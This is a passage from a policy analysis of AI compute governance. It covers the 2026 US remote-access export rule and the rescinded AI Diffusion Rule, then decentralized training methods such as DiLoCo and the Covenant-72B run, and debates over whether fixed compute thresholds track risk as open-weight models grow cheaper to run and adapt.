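BIS also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, and 758 H100s are enough to run many copies of one. The total compute used in training is irrelevant to that goal, so a hardware threshold is the more natural choice. With a hardware threshold, the exporter also doesn't have to predict what the customer will train.

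### Adding up linked datacenters

The 2022 supercomputer definition and the 2023 executive order both set thresholds for machines in a single place, so an operator could stay below them by spreading its chips over several sites.

The new rule adds up the compute at "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator provides a Chinese developer with 500 H100s at each of four sites, each site supplies only 7.9 million aggregate TPP. But if the sites are linked, the total is 31.6 million, which is well over the threshold.

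This definition could apply broadly to large cloud companies, which routinely balance work among datacenters and copy data between them. If a company rents 40 H100s to Chinese customers at each of 20 linked sites, the total of 800 chips exceeds the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the compute they provide to Chinese and other covered customers from the rest. It also identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for public comments.

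The rule's effect also depends on whether the 12 million threshold applies to each customer or to all covered customers together. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to compute for both "an entity" and "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese firms renting 100 H100s each at one site would exceed the threshold together, but none would come close to it alone.

The linked-datacenter test works best when a single operator divides a job among its own sites. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated companies. If the developer could use the 3,500 chips as one machine, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 12 weeks at 40 percent utilization. BIS could argue that the developer had linked the sites itself, but each operator would see only its own contract, for about 11 million aggregate TPP, and might not know about the others. Cloud know-your-customer schemes have the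 same weakness.

### Licenses for five more countries

BIS also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. This requirement is based on the destination, so it doesn't depend on having Chinese customers or exceeding 12 million TPP.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if they meet reporting conditions. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Singapore without a license for each shipment, while a Singaporean competitor needs one, as does a local hospital that wants to buy its own servers. The exemption could push customers in these countries toward American clouds, which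 would give the United States more oversight but the customers less control over their computing.

The rule also addresses a different route, in which a company designs its own accelerator and has a foreign factory make it. If the designer is based in a country that needs a license for these chips, the rule makes it harder to show the factory that a new chip is not a controlled datacenter accelerator.

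### How the AI Diffusion Rule would have worked

The November rule also formally rescinded the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a much broader attempt to control where AI chips go. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the framework, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025 under the Biden administration. It created a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips and sorted countries into tiers.

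Each country in the middle tier would have had an allocation. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) gives the limit as 790 million TPP per country for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could have doubled its country's allocation by committing to protect the chips in line with US security interests. Exporters would have had to state the total TPP of each order on the license application, which would have let BIS keep a running total for each country.

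An allocation of this kind limits the number of chips, regardless of who uses them. A company that trained models on its own hardware would have used up part of the allocation, just like a cloud company with thousands of customers. BIS would not have needed customer records to count the chips, which is a considerable advantage for overseeing private datacenters. But the allocation did not distinguish between one large owner and many small ones. One developer with all 50,000 H100s could have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months, while 65 smaller owners could have split the same chips without any of them coming near that threshold.

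The AI Diffusion Rule also required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The November rule removed this control.

The government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Some provisions stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which left companies unsure which parts still applied. The November 2026 rule replaces a count of all the chips in a country with a check on who is using a particular datacenter. This burdens most foreign buyers far less, but it requires much more knowledge of their customers.

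### Which private datacenters stay outside the rule?

The following examples apply the two new license requirements to different owners and users.

| Datacenter | License because of Chinese users? | License because of the country? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian company renting 500 H100s to a Chinese developer at one unlinked site | No | Yes |
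| Malaysian hospital using its own 80 H100s | No | Yes |
| American cloud company in Singapore with only European customers | No | No, if it meets the reporting conditions |
| French developer using its own 3,200 H100s in France | No | No |
| American developer using its own cluster in Texas | No | No |

The rule's largest omission is American companies' domestic clusters. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio has about 700 times as much computing power as the rule's threshold, but Meta doesn't need an export license to install chips there, and the rule doesn't require it to report what it trains. The omission fits the drafters' aim of keeping computing power from foreign adversaries, but it means the rule doesn't help check the total computing power an American developer uses for training.

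The French developer could reach the EU's training threshold in about 90 days, but BIS would have no reason under this rule to ask about the training run. If the developer later leased 1,000 of its chips to a Chinese company, it would need a license. The rule can therefore apply to a private datacenter only once its owner rents out chips to others.

Chinese companies can apparently still rent large clusters inside the United States, because the rule covers exports and transfers of chips abroad. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap.

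### Reactions and doubts about enforcement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS now has to interpret and enforce the 132-page text. The government also skipped the round of comments that usually comes before a rule takes effect, so companies are submitting their first formal comments now, with a deadline of January 19, 2027.

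The law firm Morrison Foerster also considers BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier datacenter deals with Chinese customers "significant but contestable". Companies that made such deals could cite the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014. The dispute could affect whether BIS penalizes them for those deals, even if they stop serving the customers by February.

The governments of Singapore and Malaysia responded cautiously. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Singapore is discussing the details with US authorities and says it does not condone companies using their association with the country to evade other countries' laws. Malaysia said its datacenters must comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of datacenter investment since 2021, and analysts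 warned that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth.

Both countries have good reason to cooperate. BIS has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing, and it can put companies involved in evasion on the Entity List. Experts interviewed for CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) saw a chance for the region to strengthen its own oversight. A local regulator could inspect a datacenter more easily than BIS can, if its government gave it the authority and the staff.

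Early signs suggest that companies are taking the rule seriously. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers delayed or canceled after the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would rent about 125,000 GPUs for a year at the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX. Some of this business may resume once BIS issues licenses, so the figure does not measure computing power permanently denied to China.

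Detecting violations will be harder than discouraging openly Chinese customers. A cluster of 758 H100s draws only about one megawatt before cooling, so it is easy to miss inside a larger datacenter. To find an illegal rental, BIS would usually need the operator's records or an informant, and a customer might hide its Chinese parent behind several shell companies. The "knowledge" standard helps BIS punish an operator that ignored obvious warnings, but it is much less useful against one that a customer deceived.

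The rule also doesn't affect restricted chips already in China. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of them have arrived. At the power draw of an H100 server, that would be about 1.2 million H100s, toward the upper end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips through 2025. The comparison is rough because newer chips do more work with the same electricity, and the two estimates may cover different periods.

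Congress may add further restrictions. Lawmakers want to include several export control measures in the annual defense bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026).

SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may move training to China and run their finished models abroad. Running models abroad would still require a license above 12 million TPP, but that work is much easier than training to divide among small, separate sites. Moving training to China would probably leave the laboratories with fewer or slower chips. It would also leave the United States with no foreign cloud company to question and little chance of inspecting the datacenters.

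## Can a large training run be split among many sites?

Training is harder to divide among sites than running a finished model, because all the machines are changing the same model and have to keep exchanging those changes. Developers have done it in two ways, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance problems, treats as separate paradigms. Large companies already train leading models across their own campuses, which they link with private fiber. Smaller groups pool machines over the open internet, but their largest runs have used about a thousandth of the compute used to train a leading model.

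### Why training needs fast links

In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model. At every training step, each group processes its share of a batch of text and computes a gradient, a list of small adjustments to the parameters that would have improved the model's predictions. The groups then exchange their gradients, average them and apply the average to every copy. The time this takes is at least

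exchange time = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ link speed

For a model with 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each, one exchange is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. Over a line that carries 1 gigabit per second, that takes 1,600 seconds, or almost 27 minutes. In a run of 200,000 steps with one exchange per step, the exchanges alone would take about ten years. The usual exchange method sends about twice this much data, so the actual time would be longer. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 this way over home connections, at 60 megabits per second, would take about 5,000 years.

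Datacenters avoid the problem with very fast networks. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the speed of links between chips in one server at hundreds of gigabytes per second and of links between servers at tens of gigabytes per second. Internet connections typically carry hundreds of megabits per second, and a message can take a tenth of a second to arrive, compared with a few millionths of a second in a datacenter. Engineers also overlap communication with calculation, so the chips spend little time waiting.

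Training a large model requires even more communication than this, because the model doesn't fit on one chip. Developers split individual calculations among chips (tensor parallelism) or give each group of chips a few of the model's layers (pipeline parallelism). Meta combined four such methods to train its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. All the chips had to work in sync, so one failure could stop the whole run, and Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

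### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

The simplest remedy is to exchange updates less often. If the sites in the example exchange them only every 500 steps, the 1,600-second wait adds an average of 3.2 seconds per step. If each step takes 10 seconds to compute, the sites compute for 5,000 seconds and wait for 1,600, so the chips are busy 76 percent of the time.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, turned this into a practical training method. Its name stands for "distributed low-communication". Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone for several hundred inner steps, using its own share of the data and a standard optimizer, AdamW. Each site then subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The sites average these differences and use the result for one outer step, which updates the shared model:

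Δ = average over all sites of (θ_old − θ_site)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, and OuterOpt is the rule for the outer step. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two sites change it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences, 0.10 and 0.06, average 0.08, so simple averaging would give 0.92. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If those rounds lowered the parameter too, its new value can be below 0.92. Douillard, Feng and colleagues got their best results with Nesterov momentum.

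The method lowers model quality because the copies drift apart between exchanges. According to Epoch AI, taking 500 inner steps between exchanges reduced quality only slightly, but the reduction grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI uses a scaling study by Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, to calculate that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. An eight-site run therefore needs about 1.5 times as much compute to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI extrapolates that a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much, though it calls this extrapolation naive.

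Later methods also shrink each exchange. Sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 would reduce the 1,600 seconds in the example to 400 and keep the chips busy 93 percent of the time. SparseLoCo, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used in *Covenant-72B*, sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This averages 0.22 bits per parameter, 146 times less than sending every value at 32 bits. Each site saves what it left out and adds it to the next round, so small changes are delayed instead of lost.

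Another refinement, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them one at a time while training continues. This lowers the peak load on the network, but faster sites still have to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes this wait by having a central program collect updates from whichever sites are ready and leave out those that have failed or fallen behind.

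In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, a system with eight separate groups of chips spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for conventional training that can continue on fewer chips after a failure. In an actual training run without simulated failures, the method trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. That model averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, and a conventionally trained model scored 70.1. The method matched conventional training in models of up to 9 billion parameters, which suggests that Epoch AI's penalty for eight sites may be too high for newer methods. Nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier model.

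### The record over the open internet

The table lists four of the largest or most recent public runs. Total compute comes from the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens. The last column compares each run with xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Run | Model and data | Total FLOP | Participants | Efficiency | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
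| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each | Computing 82% of the time | About 8,000 |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants only | – | About 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI's Templar network, 2026) | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 | 17 on average, with at least 8 B200s each | Computing 94.5% of the time | About 1,050 |
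| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, 2026) | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 63% of an H100 cluster's | About 19,000 |

Comparison with Grok 4 overstates the gap for INTELLECT-1, which is older, and understates it for the 2026 runs. If the largest training runs have kept growing at the fivefold yearly rate that Epoch AI found, the largest used about 3,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B when that model appeared in March 2026, and about 100,000 times as much as Pluralis-8B in July. The efficiency figures measure different things. Covenant-72B's 94.5 percent is the share of time not spent on exchanges, and doesn't include any loss of quality from training separately.

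Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that the method works. Its participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds. INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, needed more than eight minutes for each exchange. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent, and the Consilience checkpoint scored 24.2 percent, no better than guessing among four answers. Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained in a datacenter on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent, though it beat Covenant-72B on several other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B was a good result for the method but was not competitive with other models in 2026.

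Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant run. A validator program tested whether each participant's update improved the model on a small sample of data, and a blockchain system rewarded useful contributions. In total, at least 70 participants contributed to the run.

The network's speed is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated it at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s in December 2025, about 1/300 of the effective speed of the largest datacenters. But the batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues report imply an average of about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The network could reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over four months at the higher speed, but would need more than four years at the lower one.

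Pluralis-8B used much weaker hardware. Avraham and colleagues divided the model's layers among machines, so a participant needed only enough memory for one part, and they compressed the data passing between parts about a hundredfold. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run. The pool's combined peak speed was equal to that of about 41 H100s, and reaching 10^25 FLOP at the speed it achieved in the run would take 36 years.

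This design also raises the legal question of who counts as the developer, since no contributor ever holds the complete model. The AI Act and the state laws put their duties on the developer. Pluralis would be the obvious candidate for this run, because it admitted the participants and ran the services that monitored the run and saved the model. A regulator might struggle to identify the developer of a project that had no such company at its center.

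Reinforcement learning is easier to divide than the initial training, because many machines can generate answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model while a smaller group scores the answers and updates the model. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, using more than 800 machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Generating answers took four times as much compute as updating the model. As developers spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning, a larger share of a training run can take place far from the main cluster.

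### Training across a company's own campuses

Companies with private fiber can usually keep the ordinary method of exchanging updates at every step. According to *multicluster training*, a reference page on Glenn Lockwood's website, Google trained its first Gemini models across several sites, and OpenAI has confirmed using several clusters for GPT-4.5. Microsoft built a network, partly for this purpose, that carries up to 400 terabits per second between its AI datacenters.

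Meta has published the most detail on training across buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs across several. Meta keeps the most demanding communication inside small zones of each building and uses data parallelism between buildings. The GPUs can send the gradients for one layer while still calculating those for the next, so most of the delay doesn't slow training. Only 11.3 percent of the traffic crossed between buildings, and nearly all messages between them arrived within 85 microseconds.

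Meta now wants to train on millions of GPUs. Li and colleagues write that power shortages will force it to use several regions, some more than 200 kilometers apart. They tested longer connections with spools of up to 500 kilometers of fiber. They considered only methods that leave the training result unchanged, so Meta's approach doesn't have DiLoCo's quality penalty.

Google is also testing training with infrequent exchanges between sites. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in April that it had used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At 16 bits per parameter, sending a full copy of that model over such a link would take 38 to 96 seconds. A company with several datacenters could therefore split a training run among them without laying new fiber, at least for a model of that size.

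Smaller companies can now buy a linked cluster as a product. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a service that joins two datacenters 83 kilometers apart and presents their GPUs to the customer as a single cluster.

### How far could each kind grow?

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run that a company splits among 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometers of fiber would connect the sites. Together, the sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. At 30 percent utilization, these could complete 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4.

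Whether the sites can exchange updates fast enough depends on how long each training step takes. Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters, 2,000 trillion tokens of training data and batches of 1.1 billion tokens. That makes about 1.8 million steps of at most 4.8 seconds each. To slow training by at most 5 percent, the sites would have to exchange updates in about a quarter of a second. Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometers of fiber, which leaves enough time if each link carries 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the datacenters.

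The weakest assumption is that the power is available. Epoch AI concedes that these plants probably couldn't supply that much, and uses them to show what might exist in the region. The batch size is also extrapolated from much smaller models, and smaller batches would leave less time for each exchange. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses up to about a gigawatt, because extra sites require more permits and engineering work and add points of failure. Above 10 gigawatts, it expects them to link sites that each draw between several hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts.

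Epoch AI thinks the supply of machines will be the main limit on training over the internet, since better compression could allow much larger runs over existing connections. The largest internet runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they will. It used two earlier networks to estimate how many machines such projects might attract.

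| Comparison | What it had | Possible 100-day training run |
|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins | 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Bitcoin mining | About $30 billion of equipment, enough to pay for a gigawatt AI datacenter | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |

A training run on the scale of Folding@home would be twice the European threshold but a fifth of the threshold in California and New York. One on the scale of Bitcoin would be 30 times those states' threshold. Bitcoin's size shows how much money a decentralized network can attract, but mining machines can't train AI models, so participants would have to buy accelerators. Folding@home is closer to what volunteers might contribute from hardware they already own, though they gave that computing time to medical research and might give less to an AI company. Epoch AI concludes that internet training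 probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

### What splitting does to the thresholds

The concern is that regulators could no longer identify a large training run by looking for a large building. A developer could keep each site below a single-site limit, such as the one in the 2023 executive order, while exceeding that limit in total. Commodity clusters in the 1990s similarly exceeded limits written for single computers. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no fundamental technical barrier prevents decentralized training. Pluralis has a commercial interest in that claim, but its own run and Covenant's support it at a modest scale. Epoch AI concludes that such projects limit which models a government can regulate if enforcement relies on large datacenters.

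The opposing argument is that splitting a run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* takes the calmer view in its title. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days still takes about 32,000 H100s, and somebody has to buy, house and power them. By Epoch AI's estimate of the penalty, a developer using DiLoCo across eight sites would need about 48,000 to train an equally good model. The run would then perform 1.5 × 10^26 operations, putting it even further above the legal threshold. Training thresholds apply to total operations wherever they take place, so splitting a run doesn't change the developer's duties, but it does affect how hard it is to check compliance.

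For the largest companies, the calmer view is clearly right. Epoch AI's example divides a 10-gigawatt project among 23 very large datacenters, each with its own permits and power supply. The average site would perform almost 9 × 10^20 operations per second, and even the smallest would be well above the executive order's old limit of 10^20. In a volunteer network, by contrast, a participant with eight B200s is far too small to reach any site threshold, but the whole Covenant run used less than a twentieth of the compute that triggers the strictest European rules.

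The harder cases are between these two, at around 10^25 FLOP. A single cluster would need about 3,200 H100s to finish a run of this size in 90 days, and eight sites using DiLoCo would need about 4,800, or 600 each. None of those sites would look unusual among ordinary datacenters. A chip supplier could notice one company ordering all 4,800, but would be much less likely to notice eight companies each buying their own. A rule that counts linked sites together, as the US remote-access rule does, would cover this arrangement, but regulators would still need a way to find out that the eight sites were training the same model.

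## What can be done on private hardware below the thresholds?

A training threshold doesn't apply to an organization that downloads a finished model, because it doesn't need a training run. In November 2026 the strongest downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It led the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that anyone can run it independently.

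### One server, or two

K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. Only about 104 billion of them are active for any one token, but the chips have to hold all of them in memory:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Storing 2.8 trillion parameters takes 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Moonshot published Kimi K3, the July 2026 model on which K3.1 Pro is based, in a 4-bit format that takes up 1.56 terabytes in practice. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 12 of them could just hold the file. A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face reported running K3 on 16 H200s in two standard servers, which produced 17 tokens per second for a single request and 147 per second for 54 requests at once. That is slow for a commercial service but enough for a small team.

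Nvidia's newer B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so one server with eight of them can hold the whole model. The *Kimi K3* guide for vLLM, a popular program for running models, gives eight GB300s, a version of the same chip, as the minimum. The British retailer Scan listed an eight-B300 server, the *PNY NVIDIA DGX 8x B300 2,100GB AI Server System*, for about £540,000 as a pre-order with no delivery date. The American seller Exxact priced a similar server, which draws about 15 kilowatts, at $413,237. According to the cloud company Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators to serve many users efficiently.

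The 16 H200s have an aggregate TPP of about 253,000, or 2 percent of the threshold in the US remote-access rule. The hospital with 80 H100s would have enough memory for three copies of the model.

Several smaller models come fairly close to K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis' index of general capability.

| Model | Total parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 341 |
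| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 276 GB | 324 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 323 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 billion | 90 GB | 320 |

The Qwen model would fit on a single H200, though compressing a model to 4 bits can make it less accurate.

How close these models are to the best closed ones depends on the test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. K3.1 Pro does less well on Agent Arena, which scores models on users' reactions and on errors during the users' own tasks. After more than 17,500 sessions, it ranked first among open models but 13th overall, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

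### What it costs to adapt the model

The owner can also train the model further. Tools for reinforcement learning on K3 were available on the day Moonshot released its weights, as LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes. The cheapest method leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. For a billion tokens of new text, the usual formula gives at most

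6 × 104 billion × 1 billion ≈ 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP

Two B300 servers could do this in about a day at 20 percent utilization. Renting them for a month would cost about $80,000 at the price listed in DataPacket's *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)*.

Changing every parameter takes far more memory. The standard method needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's records. For K3.1 Pro, that is 45 terabytes, which requires at least 20 servers. Renting them for a month would cost about $800,000, plus the cost of a faster network than the one DataPacket lists. In that month, their 160 chips could perform about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to process 300 billion tokens.

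The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. The amount of compute Moonshot used to train K3 is uncertain, but if it was 10^25 FLOP, the 160 chips would take about 18 months to reach a third of it. The main obstacles for a private owner are getting good data and hiring skilled engineers.

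### How quickly does small hardware catch up?

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 on text prediction and estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over two years, so a 90-day training run would need 320 H100s instead of 3,200. At the ends of the range, the same reduction would take about one and a half or nearly four years. Moonshot says K3's design gives 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of compute (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*), but this is a developer's figure for its own product.

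Hardware improves more slowly. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the 2016 P100, which is a gain of roughly 1.5-fold a year.

The cost of using AI has fallen fastest of all. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI research, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

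The rate was 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. It slows with time, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a lower rate of 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms alone accounting for about 3-fold. It also cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

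These price trends don't reliably show what a private owner can do. A price includes the seller's profit or loss, and the cheap model in the science example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, is not available for download.

The lag between closed and downloadable models is a more direct measure. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. The best open model on that measure was GLM-5.3, which fits on four H200s at 4 bits. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on one consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several general measures. Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, so the lag in practical usefulness may be longer, as K3.1 Pro's rank on Agent Arena suggests.

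### Capability that the training total misses

A training total stops growing when training ends, but an owner can get more out of the finished model by spending more compute on each problem. The model can reason at greater length or make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the model solves a difficult programming problem only 5 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of 54 attempts works is 94 percent. The true chance would be lower because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The 16 H200s in the deployment report could make 54 attempts of 5,000 tokens each in about half an hour. Repeated attempts help only if the owner can recognize the right answer, which is often easy for software and much harder for a laboratory procedure.

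Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, passes on ability without repeating the work that produced it. In its January 2025 report on the R1 model, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a model with 32 billion parameters. The model solved 47 percent of the problems from an American mathematics competition after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6 percent when it was instead fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by the much larger R1.

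Distillation needs little compute. Generating a billion tokens with K3.1 Pro takes about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, and training a 30-billion-parameter model on them takes about the same amount. The total is roughly 1/25,000 of the European threshold. It excludes the compute used to train K3.1 Pro, because somebody else did that training.

Most legal compute totals include reinforcement learning done after the initial training, but this can change a model's abilities much more than it changes the total. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more of this training. It scores 61 percent on Moonshot AI's own test of long programming tasks, up from 56 percent, and its net score on Agent Arena rose from 0.9 to 5.1 percent. Heim and Koessler's proposal to leave such additions out of the count therefore makes less sense now than it did in 2024.

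Two models trained with the same amount of compute can also carry different risks if their training data differs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro's weights. An owner with suitable data could try to train the missing skills back in.

### Does compute track risk?

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the usual formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the Llama model about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much, so a regulator ranking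 the two by compute would have ranked the weaker model higher.

Heim and Koessler can accept this example, because they defend the threshold only as a first filter for new models, which developers build at about the same time with similar methods. Falcon and Llama 3 8B came out a year apart, and neither came near 10^25 FLOP. Hooker's objection is stronger against treating every model below the threshold as harmless. The laws in force do not classify these models as harmless, but they require little or nothing of their developers.

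The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that training thresholds lose much of their force if abilities come increasingly from compute spent at the time of use. But weights that anyone can download would also matter less, because users would need a lot of hardware to get the best results from them. One server can run K3.1 Pro, but it can't run thousands of copies that reason for hours.

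### Thresholds that move

Hooker recommended replacing fixed thresholds with ones that adjust to the models released each year, and combining compute with other indicators of risk. Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. Frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so a threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP has to rise to 2.5 × 10^26 in two years to keep covering only the leading developers. To keep covering models of the same ability, it has to fall to about 1.3 × 10^24 over the same period, if the compute those models require falls at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of 200. Officials faced the same choice with the MTOPS limits in the 1990s, and they kept raising the limits largely because commodity hardware kept exceeding them.

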